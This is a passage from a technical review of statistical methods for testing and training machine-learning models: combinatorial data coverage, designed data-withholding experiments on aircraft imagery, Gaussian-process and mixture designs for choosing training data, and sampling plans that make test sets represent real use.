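| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
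| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

At every rotation angle, the network did much worse on uncovered images, so coverage can pick out difficult test cases, but it is much less reliable for picking out easy ones. At 90 degrees, 6,848 images had all their pairs covered, yet the network got only 21% of them right. Rotation was not one of the factors, and the map of regions only partly captured it.

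The last two columns show another problem. The share of test combinations missing from training, which a tester would use to judge whether a model is ready for new conditions, stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. The reverse share, of training combinations missing from the test, rises steadily as accuracy falls, but there is no clear reason why it should predict accuracy in general. A detector trained on deserts and snowfields should lose no accuracy when used only in deserts, yet this measure would show a large gap.

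Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, using 30,000 test images of digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The first set, 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, left 1,337 test images uncovered. The second, 12,000 digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees, left only 232 uncovered. The network trained on the second set was also more accurate overall, at about 85% against 73%, but nearly all the gain came from images that both sets covered. That network had more training images and had trained at one of the three test angles, so the gain is weak evidence that better coverage improves accuracy.

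When the team chose retraining images by coverage gaps, the result contradicted the one from California. Fine-tuning the upright-digit network only on uncovered images did not improve it, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample made the sample less useful. Cody and colleagues suspect that these images were isolated edge cases that distorted the network's boundaries between digits. But sampling more broadly from the regions of the map that contained uncovered images worked better than random sampling. Coverage gaps may therefore be better for deciding where to collect data than for picking individual images.

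### Withholding one combination at a time

The digit result depended on the choice of factors. In early trials without the map of regions, coverage had no correlation with error, because ink and closed loops hardly change when a digit turns. Anyone using coverage therefore needs to know which factors affect the model. Virginia Tech's method for finding out, systematic inclusion and exclusion, is a designed experiment on training data. Lanus and Freeman describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

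1. Build a universal test set that contains every combination of interest.
2. Pick one combination, such as winter with low resolution, and build a training set that leaves it out.
3. Train a new model from scratch, keeping the size of the training set, the architecture and the training settings the same as for the other models.
4. Split the universal test set into images that contain the withheld combination and images that do not, and compare the model's performance on the two groups.
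5. Repeat for the other combinations, and test statistically which factors make a difference.

Some conditions are difficult no matter how much training data a model has, so the experiment also needs control models whose training data included the combination being tested. Suppose a control model finds 90% of aircraft in snow and 94% elsewhere, while a model trained without snow finds 75% and 94%. The gap is 4 points for the control model and 19 for the other. The difficulty of snow accounts for 4 of those 19 points, and the missing training images account for the other 15.

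This gives stronger evidence than the California comparison, because the experimenter creates the gap in the data and holds other things constant. But testing every two-way combination of five factors with three levels each would take 90 rounds of training, one for each combination. The dataset also needs enough images of each rare combination to supply both the test set and the control models.

The group applied the method to RarePlanes, a public image collection that Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues (2020) built to test the value of computer-generated training images. Its real images come from 253 satellite scenes of 112 locations in 22 countries, and annotators marked about 14,700 aircraft by hand. To vary the landscapes and seasons, Shermeyer's team chose most of the sites by random sampling from large airfields in the United States and Europe, stratified by climate zone. Each scene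 comes with records of when and how the satellite took it. Researchers have also used the collection to study adaptive choice of training images.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), a talk with the same title as the digit study, gives the results for five factors. Precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, recall is the share of real aircraft that the detector finds, and F1 combines the two. Each p-value comes from a test of whether withholding combinations changed performance on the images that contain them.

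| Factor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 | 0.0218 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 | 0.0627 |
| Viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 | 0.3729 |

At the usual 5% cutoff, biome, hour of day and resolution affect both precision and recall, season affects recall only, and viewing angle affects neither. The control models' precision and recall did not differ significantly between the two groups of test images (p = 0.42 for precision and 0.90 for recall), so the withheld combinations do not seem to have been inherently harder.

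As with the radar interactions, the number of tests matters. F1 is calculated from precision and recall, so the table has about ten separate tests. At a cutoff of 0.05, these would produce half a false alarm on average if no factor mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. Biome and hour of day pass easily, while resolution and season fail. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the reported effects on average. Under that rule, resolution just passes and season still fails. The evidence that season matters is therefore weak. The evidence that it affects recall but not precision is even weaker, because p-values of 0.04 and 0.15 are compatible with effects of the same size.

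The p-values also call for caution because the regression behind them weights each result by the number of test items, but aircraft in the same scene share an airport, a landscape and an hour. A hundred aircraft from one scene provide less information than a hundred from separate scenes, and an analysis that treats them as independent produces p-values that are too small. Withholding a biome also withholds particular airports, because biome is tied to location. Repeating the training with different random seeds and grouping the analysis by scene would show how robust the result is.

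The result for viewing angle applies only to the angles in the collection, which run from 3 to 30 degrees away from straight down. It is weak evidence about images taken at 50 degrees. Even within the tested range, a small effect could exist.

### Frequency, missing factors and bins

Snow appears in 23 of the 253 RarePlanes scenes, or about 9%. Coverage would count snow as present even if only one scene contained it. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because a faulty combination of inputs usually fails every time and one test will find it. But a model learns from repetition, so one example may have almost no effect. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, a pilot with one public dataset and several classical learning algorithms. They varied how unevenly combinations appeared in the training data and found that imbalance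 sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Adding more data did not always remove the effect, and standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict it. Requiring a minimum number of examples would therefore help only if someone could work out the minimum, which probably differs between combinations.

Coverage also depends on which factors people record. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use the term "novelty" for data that appear to lie inside the intended domain only because the domain's description lacks a parameter. The computer-generated part of RarePlanes is a likely example. Its 50,000 images are divided evenly among five biomes and, separately, among four kinds of weather. Yet on a standard measure of detection, a detector trained only on these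 images scored 87 out of 100 when tested on real images, compared with 97 for one trained on real images. The synthetic images show only 15 locations, which may explain some of the loss, but they also differ from real images in ways that the weather and biome labels don't record.

Some methods don't use recorded factors. DataEval's *Coverage* flags images that have too few similar images in the same dataset. In its example, a dataset has plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches, a gap that a typical check of the recorded data would miss. Another method, Input Distribution Coverage, uses a type of autoencoder to learn factors from the images, then counts combinations of those factors. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that the learned factors are usable only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data. They are therefore least dependable when a detector has left its operating envelope,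 which is when a warning would be most useful.

Even with the right factors, the score depends on how the tester divides them into levels. A dataset with day and night images at both short and long range has a two-way coverage of 4/4. If the tester adds dusk as a third level of lighting and has no dusk images, the same data score 4/6. Very fine levels make almost any dataset look incomplete, while coarse ones hide gaps. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, describes a related choice for altered inputs. If the tester treats each altered image and each altered text as a single level, two-way coverage requires pairing every altered image with every altered text. Splitting each alteration into its type and strength allows fewer tests but weakens the guarantee.

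### Learning better factors

For tables of measurements, the factors are the raw features, and coverage over them predicts errors in some datasets but not in others. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, tried to reduce this dependence on the dataset. Metric learning transforms the data to bring examples of the same class closer together and move examples of different classes further apart. They applied three metric learning methods to six public datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, and divided each transformed feature into five bins. They then compared how much the correctly classified and misclassified test examples overlapped with the training data. A bigger difference would make coverage a better warning of errors.

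Cody and Freeman compared the best of the three metric learning methods with the original features on each dataset, for two-, three- and four-way combinations. Metric learning did better in 10 of the 18 cases, the same in five and worse in three. The three worse results were all on a dataset of rice grains, and they acknowledge that coverage still depends heavily on the dataset.

The experiment probably makes the method look better than it is. Choosing the best of three transformations after seeing the results favours metric learning. The transformations also used the class labels of all the data, including the test examples, and those labels would not be available for new cases in the field. In addition, the groups of correct and incorrect answers differ greatly in size. On the rice data, a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 701 of 762 test examples right and 61 wrong. Even if errors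 occurred at random, the group of 61 would contain fewer of the training combinations because it is smaller. This would also make the difference grow with accuracy, which is the pattern that Cody and Freeman found. Comparing the errors with equally small random samples of correct answers would remove this effect.

### The dispute over coverage in neural networks

Much of the published criticism concerns coverage measured inside the model. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, is the share of a neural network's neurons that a test set activates beyond some threshold. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. Later versions divide each neuron's output range into bins or count combinations of active neurons.

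In 2019, Li and colleagues objected that most possible combinations of neuron states correspond to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network, and very few to natural images. Their first experiments also found no correlation between coverage and the number of natural images that a network misclassified. Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and found that sets with higher coverage, on one measure based on pairs of neurons, tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial images (a correlation of −0.54). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and judged coverage a poor indicator of that number.

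Cody and colleagues gave a good reply to the first objection in the digit study, which was that set difference coverage compares two sets of natural images and so ignores the vast number of combinations that never occur. They also wrote that their results falsify the claim that coverage and error are uncorrelated, because the data amount to a network's input layer. This goes too far, since Li and colleagues had measured the activity of neurons, and a correlation between four hand-picked properties of digits and accuracy does not refute a finding about neurons.

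A more recent critique, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), sets out what any coverage measure should do and examines one based on the variance of neuron outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set of tests can only reveal more. The measure's inventors had avoided such drops by ignoring any test that lowered the score, but this made the result depend on the order of the tests. In 20 random orderings of the same images, the lowest score was as much as 10% below the highest. Combinatorial coverage of input data never falls when images are added, does not depend on their order, and has a maximum of 1.

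Kim and colleagues add that coverage differs from the power to reveal faults, because a test set made up only of edge cases may expose many faults while covering little. They recommend judging measures against real or deliberately inserted faults, and *M$^3$-Test* likewise scores a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposes. Researchers could test the aircraft work in a similar way by holding out each of the 112 locations in RarePlanes in turn, predicting the loss of accuracy there from coverage alone, and comparing the prediction with the measured loss. This would give more than a hundred transfers instead of the two in California.

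## Choosing which training data to collect next

Measuring coverage can reveal that a training set lacks a condition, but not how much the model would gain from more examples of it. A developer with money for fifty more aerial images still has to decide how many should show snow. Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, propose retraining a detector on many different mixes of the images already available and using the results to choose the next batch. The Pentagon's operational test office supported the work.

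Collecting images is expensive when each one requires a flight, but much of the research on active learning, in which a developer chooses the examples a model learns from, assumes that raw data are cheap and only labelling is expensive. Flowers and colleagues therefore choose which images to collect by their metadata, which are facts recorded about an image but not shown to the model, such as the weather. They treat the model's performance as a response surface with two factors, the number of training images with snow and the number without.

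### Gaussian processes

Nobody knows the shape of this surface in advance, so a quadratic may fit badly. A Gaussian process is more flexible. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Before seeing data, the tester assumes that the values at two points x and x′ have covariance

τ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / θ)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the points. τ² sets how widely the function varies, and θ sets how far apart two points can be before their values become nearly unrelated. A third parameter allows for noise in each result. Flowers and colleagues estimate all three from the data.

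Suppose the tester expects scores of about 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and the first mix tested scores 90. At a mix whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, the prediction rises to 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 88 and its standard deviation falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6. At a distant mix with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 81 and the standard deviation is still 9.9. If the measured score itself has a random error of 5 points, the nearby prediction is 86.4, with a standard deviation of 7.0. Each further result updates the predictions everywhere. For many results at once, the formulas are

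mean = k ᵀ K⁻¹ y, variance = τ² − k ᵀ K⁻¹ k

where y lists the scores relative to the prior mean, K holds the covariances among the tested mixes, including noise, and k holds those between the tested mixes and the new one.

A Gaussian process with this covariance assumes a smooth surface, an assumption the Pentagon's developmental testers distrust for machine learning. The assumption is easier to defend here because a detector's average score usually changes gradually as its training set grows.

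### How the method picks a batch

Each round has six steps:

1. Choose at random how many snow images and how many other images to train on.
2. Set aside a test sample equal to a tenth of the images collected so far, with the share of snow expected in use.
3. Draw the chosen numbers of images from the rest, train a new model and record its score on the test sample.
4. Repeat for 100 different mixes and fit a Gaussian process to the scores. Flowers and colleagues also repeat individual mixes with fresh draws, because two sets of images with the same mix can give different scores.
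5. List every way of dividing the next batch, predict the score for each, and collect the batch with the highest prediction. For 50 images there are 51 ways, from no snow to all snow.
6. Add the new images and start again.

The fifth step is extrapolation. In an artificial example, Flowers and colleagues start with 50 items of each type and want to add 20. No trial run used more than 50 of either type, so the surface is unreliable at, say, 65 of one and 55 of the other. They therefore look at smaller sets with the same proportions. Adding 20 items to 100 is a 20% increase, which corresponds to adding 8 to a set with 20 of each type. They compare the ways of dividing those 8 between the two types, do the same for other starting sizes, and average the predictions, giving more weight to the larger sets. This works if the best mix for a small training set is also about the best for a somewhat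 larger one.

The method chose 15 items of the first type and 5 of the second. The example uses an invented formula for the score, 1 − exp(−x₁x₂/(10x₁ + 15x₂)), so the best division is known to be 16 and 4. That division scores 91.1% and the worst scores 89.5%, a gap much smaller than the 5-point random error in a single run. Finding the best division therefore takes many runs and raises the score by at most 1.6 points.

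### Snow in the aircraft images

The main experiment used RarePlanes, the collection of aircraft images from the Virginia Tech coverage study, in which about 10% of images show snow. Flowers and colleagues began with 100 images and added 50 per round until they had 1,000. They ran the process three times, with snow in 25%, 50% and then 75% of the starting images. After each round, they measured the detector's F1 score on 1,000 separate images. They compared their method with four fixed rules, under which each batch contained 10% snow, 50% snow, only snow or no snow.

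All five methods performed about equally up to 250 images. After that, the all-snow rule fell clearly behind in all three runs, and it ended early because only 600 snow images were available. The other four methods finished close together. Their final training sets ranged from 2.5% snow, in a run that started at 25% and added no snow, to 52.5%, in a run that started at 75% and added half snow, so performance hardly depended on the mix across that range. The Gaussian process method ended at around 30% snow in each run.

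Three runs are enough to show that collecting only snow is a bad idea. If all five methods were equally good, the all-snow rule would have a 1 in 125 chance of coming last in all three, and a preliminary experiment had already suggested that mostly-snow training sets do worse. But three runs are too few to rank the other four methods. Even if the Gaussian process method had beaten the 10% rule every time, that would be weak evidence, because when two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three runs a quarter of the time. Each run also had a different starting share, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the same run were repeated. The successive scores within a run can't replace repeated runs, because each training set contains the one before it.

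The small number of runs reflects the cost. Training one detector took from 30 minutes to 4 hours, and each run took about a month on a shared computing cluster. (The study gives 1,000 trainings per round, but the two months of computing it estimates for a run without parallel processing fit a figure nearer 100.)

Two less demanding experiments were each repeated 100 times and included random comparators. One classified emails as spam, using the presence of special characters as metadata. The other classified handwritten digits, which the team had divided into easy and hard. In both, the Gaussian process method did at least as well as drawing new items at random from the full collection, and better than picking the mix at random. On the digits, it did better than drawing from the full collection at 120 to 160 images, but the difference had disappeared by 200. Drawing at random from the full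 collection reproduces the population's proportions, which seem to have been close to the best mix in both experiments.

Individual decisions can also go wrong. In the run that started with 75% snow, the method chose mostly snow when going from 300 to 350 images, and the score fell behind. The method corrected this mistake in the next round. To investigate it, Flowers and colleagues trained on 250 mixes at that point and repeatedly drew subsets of them. Decisions based on 100 mixes correctly favoured images without snow about 90% of the time. The figure was 98% with 150 mixes and 100% with 200, but the last figure overstates the reliability because any two subsets of 200 share at least 150 mixes. If the 90% rate held in all 18 rounds, a run would contain about two bad decisions.

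The method's practical advantage over the fixed rules is doubtful. Flowers and colleagues point out that it does not need a collection share set beforehand. But it does need the population share to set the mix of the test samples. When they instead let the test samples follow the current training mix, the method tended to choose the mix it already had, which they call a "vicious cycle". A developer who knows that 10% of images in use will show snow can collect 10% snow images, which did about as well without the extra training.

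The best mix of training data also depends on how the detector is scored. On a test set with 10% snow, raising the detection rate in snow by 20 points raises the average by only 2. A developer who must show that the detector works in snow should therefore score snow separately or set a minimum for it, and the best mix might then contain much more snow.

### The value of one more measurement

Flowers and colleagues collect the batch with the highest predicted score and ignore how uncertain each prediction is. Optimal learning accounts for that uncertainty by choosing each measurement according to how much it should improve a later decision, given its cost. A common rule is to choose the measurement with the largest knowledge gradient, which is the expected increase in the best estimate after that measurement. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes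 and Powell, 2020) explains the knowledge gradient for scientists whose experiments are expensive.

Suppose a developer can afford one large order of either snow images or clear-weather images. The developer can first run a pilot, which means buying a small batch of one type, retraining, and estimating how much the large order would raise the score. Let v be the variance of the current estimate and w the variance of the pilot's random error. The pilot will then shift the estimate by a random amount with standard deviation s = v/√(v + w). If the two estimates are d apart, the knowledge gradient is

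s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s) × Φ(−d/s)]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. With a pilot error of 1.5 points, the figures might be as follows.

| | Clear images | Snow images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated gain from the large order | 3 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation of that estimate | 2 points | 3 points |
| Likely shift after a pilot (s) | 1.60 points | 2.68 points |
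| Chance that the pilot changes the decision | 27% | 35% |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.26 points | 0.64 points |
| Cost of the pilot | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Knowledge gradient per $1,000 | 0.26 points | 0.16 points |

Without a pilot, the developer would order clear images. A pilot has value only if it might change that decision, and the snow pilot is more likely to change it because less is known about snow. However, the clear pilot looks better per dollar.

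Dividing a pilot's value by its cost can mislead. Even knowing the gain from clear images exactly would be worth only 0.40 points, which is less than the value of a single snow pilot. A developer with $4,000 set aside for pilots should therefore spend it on snow. The ratio is a better guide when leftover money has other good uses. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) covers the wider problem of buying several types of data at different prices over several rounds while minimising the total cost of reaching a target.

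The knowledge gradient accounts for only the next measurement, which is a weakness when measurements are noisy. If the pilot's error were 6 points, one clear pilot would be worth 0.015 points but two would be worth 0.051, more than three times as much. Reyes and Powell recommend calculating the value of different numbers of repetitions and using the highest average value per repetition. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) shows that the rule is not asymptotically optimal for identifying the best option, and proposes choosing the measurement that most increases the probability of picking correctly.

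### Class proportions as a mixture

An earlier study, *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments* (Lian, Freeman and colleagues, 2020), used a fixed design to test how the make-up of a training set affects a classifier. It kept the set the same size and varied the shares of three classes. Statisticians call this a mixture experiment, and first used such designs for recipes and chemical blends.

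Shares that sum to one need their own designs because no share can change alone. In an ordinary two-level factorial with three factors, the runs sit at the eight corners of a cube. If the factors are shares, only three of those corners are possible, the ones with 100% of a single class. The usual quadratic model also breaks down. Its constant term is redundant because x₁ + x₂ + x₃ always equals 1, and so are its squared terms, since x₁² = x₁ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃. What remains is

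ŷ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₃x₁x₃ + β₂₃x₂x₃

Here β₁ is the predicted response for a training set made entirely of class 1. For an equal mix of classes 1 and 2, the predicted response is β₁₂/4 higher than the average for the two pure sets.

Lian and colleagues used seven mixes of training data: three dominated by one class, three split between two classes, and one with equal shares. Every class made up at least 1% of each mix. They combined these mixes with two algorithms, a neural network and the decision-tree method XGBoost, and two datasets of gene activity in single cells. They ran each of the 28 combinations three times, and did this for three kinds of test set, in which the class shares were equal, matched the training set, or reversed its pattern. For each class they measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member.

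Training sets with equal shares of each class generally gave the highest average AUC with all three kinds of test set. All the interactions between classes were positive. When the test set also had equal shares, the interaction between classes 1 and 2 (β₁₂) was 0.60, which means that a half-and-half blend of the two raised the average AUC by 0.15 over the mean of the two single-class training sets. XGBoost's average AUC was 0.11 to 0.14 higher than the neural network's. The choice of dataset made no significant difference to the average AUC, but it affected how evenly the classifiers performed across classes in two of the three test settings.

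The study suggests balancing training sets across classes, but its fitted model predicts better performance from an unbalanced set in one case. For the neural network on one dataset, tested on equal shares of each class, the predicted average AUC is 0.81 with balanced training and 0.86 when 98% of the training examples are class 3. Class 3 examples seem to have been especially informative. A balanced set is a sensible default, but the best mix of classes depends on the data and the algorithm.

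*Do-AIQ* (2022) notes that mixture designs become harder to construct as the number of components grows. Developers of language models now face this problem when they divide a training budget among web pages, code, books and other sources. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods in which developers train small models on different mixes and fit a surrogate model, sometimes a Gaussian process, to the results.

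Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, applied the classical approach to 512 such runs with 17 sources. They kept 80 of the full model's 153 coefficients. Some sources that looked poor alone, such as scientific papers and source code, became valuable in combination with web text. In simulations, a planned design needed about 25% fewer runs than the original random design to rank mixes equally well. However, the simulations assumed the fitted quadratic was correct, which favours a design built for quadratics. The planned design also set most shares at 0, 50% or 100%, so it would give little information about a real surface that had a different shape between those values.

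### Overfitting and unrepresentative data

Choosing data to raise a test score can overfit the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good data mixes and measures each with a random error of 1 point. The highest score will on average be 1.9 points too high. Flowers and colleagues avoided this by not using the 1,000 evaluation images to choose batches. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes using certain benchmarks to refine a training set repeatedly. Scores rose more on those benchmarks than on held-out ones, though the held-out ones were also harder.

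A gain in average score can also come from a single benchmark. *MixAtlas* (Wen, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) used a Gaussian process to choose training mixes for models that handle images and text, aiming to maximize the average score on ten benchmarks, and reported results on the same ten. In one experiment, the chosen mix of image types raised the average by 1% over the strongest rival method, from 46.8 to 47.2, but nearly doubled the score on one document benchmark. Without that benchmark, the rival leads 49.3 to 47.2. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used a stricter procedure in one setting, selecting data to suit one group of benchmarks, evaluating on another, and allowing no changes after seeing the results.

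Adaptively chosen data also stop representing the population. A detector that finds 60% of aircraft in snow and 95% elsewhere will find 91.5% overall if 10% of aircraft are in snow. On a sample with 30% in snow, like the training sets that Flowers and colleagues ended up with, it would find 84.5%. Weighting each snow example by one-third (10/30) and every other example by about 1.29 (90/70) can correct this difference. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) develops similar weights for training too, but finds that the uncorrected bias can help neural networks that learn from little data.

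A developer may therefore have good reason to train on an unrepresentative sample, but should correct for this before using the sample to estimate performance in use. Weights based on snow correct only for how often snow appears. If the extra snow images came from a few northern airports, those airports will still be overrepresented among the snow images after weighting, and weighting cannot make up for airports that were never photographed.

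## Drawing a test sample that represents use

Weights can correct an unrepresentative test sample only if the tester knows how often each condition occurs in use. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock proposes a way to write down those frequencies for a whole domain and draw test cases from them.

Wiesbrock starts with a system that tells dogs from cats. It classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly, and its developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. Two testers each check it with 1,000 images.

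| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The system passes one test and fails the other, although both testers counted correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy in use is 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%.

### Giving each class of conditions a probability

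Wiesbrock's method begins with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear in the domain and their properties. Each property has a finite set of values, and each combination of values is a class. The classes do not overlap, and together they cover the domain. The modeller gives each class a probability. For example, if dogs make up 3/7 of the images and a third of dogs are black, the class of black dogs has a probability of 1/7. To build a test set, the tester draws classes at random according to these probabilities and finds or creates a concrete case for each.

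This is much harder for a driverless train. Wiesbrock's railway model covers weather, track, signals, road crossings and traffic. A track has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Even with only four possible lengths, four curvatures and two directions, a seven-section track could take 32⁷ (about 34 billion) forms, which is too many to look up a probability for each.

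The modeller instead enters the distribution of each property separately, such as how often it rains, and adds rules that link the properties. For example, it does not snow in warm weather, and high-speed lines have gentler curves. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that preserves the separate frequencies and follows the rules as closely as it can.

The separate frequencies don't determine how often conditions occur together. If 10% of journeys are in fog and 30% are in the dark, anywhere from 0 to 10% could be in both. Assuming independence gives 3%. A rule narrows the range, but it may be only an expert's guess, so Wiesbrock suggests checking the rules against data. Errors in the combined frequencies matter because a system may fail mainly in certain combinations, as the vehicle detector did at long range at night.

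A German research project used a basic version of the model to generate railway scenes for simulators. Wiesbrock has not yet compared the method in depth with conventional testing on a concrete AI system.

### How fine the classes should be

Under Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, the modeller should keep dividing classes until all cases within a class are about equally likely to make the system fail. It adapts an older software-testing rule that any two cases in a class should be equally good at exposing a given error. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

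If testers draw cases at random from real use within each class, the overall average is unbiased even when a class mixes easy and hard cases. Such a mix matters more when testers construct the cases. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, "fast" means any speed from 50 to 150 km/h, and the software picks evenly from that range. If real vehicles in this class mostly travel near 140 km/h and the system fails more often at high speed, the test will overestimate how well the system performs.

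### How many tests are enough

To decide when a test is complete, Wiesbrock treats each case as a pass or fail with failure probability *p*, which must not exceed a limit *p*₀. One criterion sets the number of tests as

n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂

where p̂ is the measured failure rate, *d* is the margin of error the tester will accept, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if p̂ is below p₀ − d. The animal classifier fails on 9.3% of images in use and the limit is 10%, so the margin can be at most 0.7 points. That requires about 7,000 images, and even then the classifier has only an even chance of passing. A sample of 1,000 could not have settled the matter, however well the testers had chosen it.

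The other criterion is for a system that is expected to fail at half the permitted rate, so that p = p₀/2:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here z₁ limits the risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and z₂ limits the risk of accepting one that fails at the rate p₀. If both risks are 5%, both values are 1.645. A p₀ of 10% then requires 291 tests, 1% requires 3,129 and 0.1% requires about 31,500. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases, which would require more than 3 billion tests. Wiesbrock therefore recommends combining the method with simulation. Both formulas fix the number of tests in advance, so testers who want to stop early need a different rule.

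Testers can also reuse old results by weighting them. Tester 1 could count each dog 4.3 times and each cat 0.63 times, which lowers the estimate from 94% to 90.7%. The standard error would be about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 images drawn at random, because the weighted estimate depends heavily on only 100 dogs.

### A confidence statement for two systems in industry

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a simpler procedure that needs no full model of the domain. It has four steps:

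1. Agree with the people who commissioned the system on the lowest acceptable score.
2. Ask a domain expert which characteristics might affect performance, divide the population into strata by those characteristics, and sample at random from each in proportion to its real share.
3. Draw 1,000 new samples with replacement from the test results and compute the score for each. The middle 95% of these scores gives a confidence interval. This technique is called bootstrapping.
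4. Divide the distance from the mean to the limit by the distance from the mean to the lower end of the interval. Albertini and colleagues call the result a capability index. They treat values below 1 as unacceptable and values above 2 as excellent.

They applied it to a system that estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. The estimate had to fall within an expert's range for at least 70% of images, and it did for 35 of 42 (83%). The bootstrap interval ran from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gives an index of (83.4 − 70)/(83.4 − 71.4), or about 1.12. They concluded that the system could be considered for deployment, with monitoring.

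That verdict depends on the type of interval. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 69.4% to 91.7% for the same 35 successes. With that interval, the index would be about 0.96 and the system would fail. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100. In a test with samples of 20 items, a common bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two prompts only 88% of the time, not the intended 95%.

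The second system detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%. Albertini and colleagues report an interval of 98.55% to 99.67% and an index of 1.98, but a sample of 9,033 frauds should give an interval about a third as wide and an index of about 5.6. Albertini and colleagues do not explain the difference, though the reported interval would fit a sample of about 1,100 frauds.

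The index depends on the size of the test as well as the quality of the system. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the width of the interval and so doubles the index for the same system. An index above 1 means only that the lower end of the interval is above the limit, which the interval already shows.

Albertini and colleagues also report no strata for either system. The deck-space system's seven failures came from images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the colour of the deck. These conditions would have been natural strata. Without knowing how often they occur, a reader can't tell whether the 83% figure applies to a typical month.

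The evaluation consisted of interviews with four practitioners, two of whom led work on the systems studied. All four called the approach useful and intended to adopt it. One pointed out that stratifying cannot fix an unrepresentative dataset. Another wanted to sample rare classes more heavily than their share of the data. In the fraud data, about one transaction in 12,100 was fraudulent, so a proportional sample of 121,000 transactions would contain about ten frauds.

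### How to divide labels among strata

When someone has to check each output by hand, the main cost is often these checks, or labels. Suppose stratum *h* accounts for a share Wₕ of use and has a true error rate pₕ, and the tester labels nₕ randomly chosen cases from it. The stratified estimate weights the measured rates p̂ₕ by share of use:

p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ, with variance Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

Proportional allocation sets nₕ = nWₕ, where *n* is the total number of labels. Neyman allocation minimises the variance for a given *n* by making nₕ proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), the stratum's share of use times its standard deviation. It therefore gives more labels to strata that are common or unpredictable.

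Suppose three strata make up 80%, 15% and 5% of use and have error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. The overall error rate is 1.6% + 1.5% + 1.5% = 4.6%. With 1,000 labels, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Labels in each stratum | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error in the rarest stratum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | about 800, 150, 50 | 0.66 points | about 6.5 points |
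| Proportional | 800, 150, 50 | 0.63 points | 6.5 points |
| Neyman | 623, 250, 127 | 0.57 points | 4.1 points |
| Equal | 333, 333, 334 | 0.67 points | 2.5 points |

Proportional allocation helps only a little because it removes only the variation between strata, which accounts for 0.0042 of the total variance of 0.0439 per label. Neyman allocation helps more, and would need only about 740 labels to match the precision of a simple random sample of 1,000.

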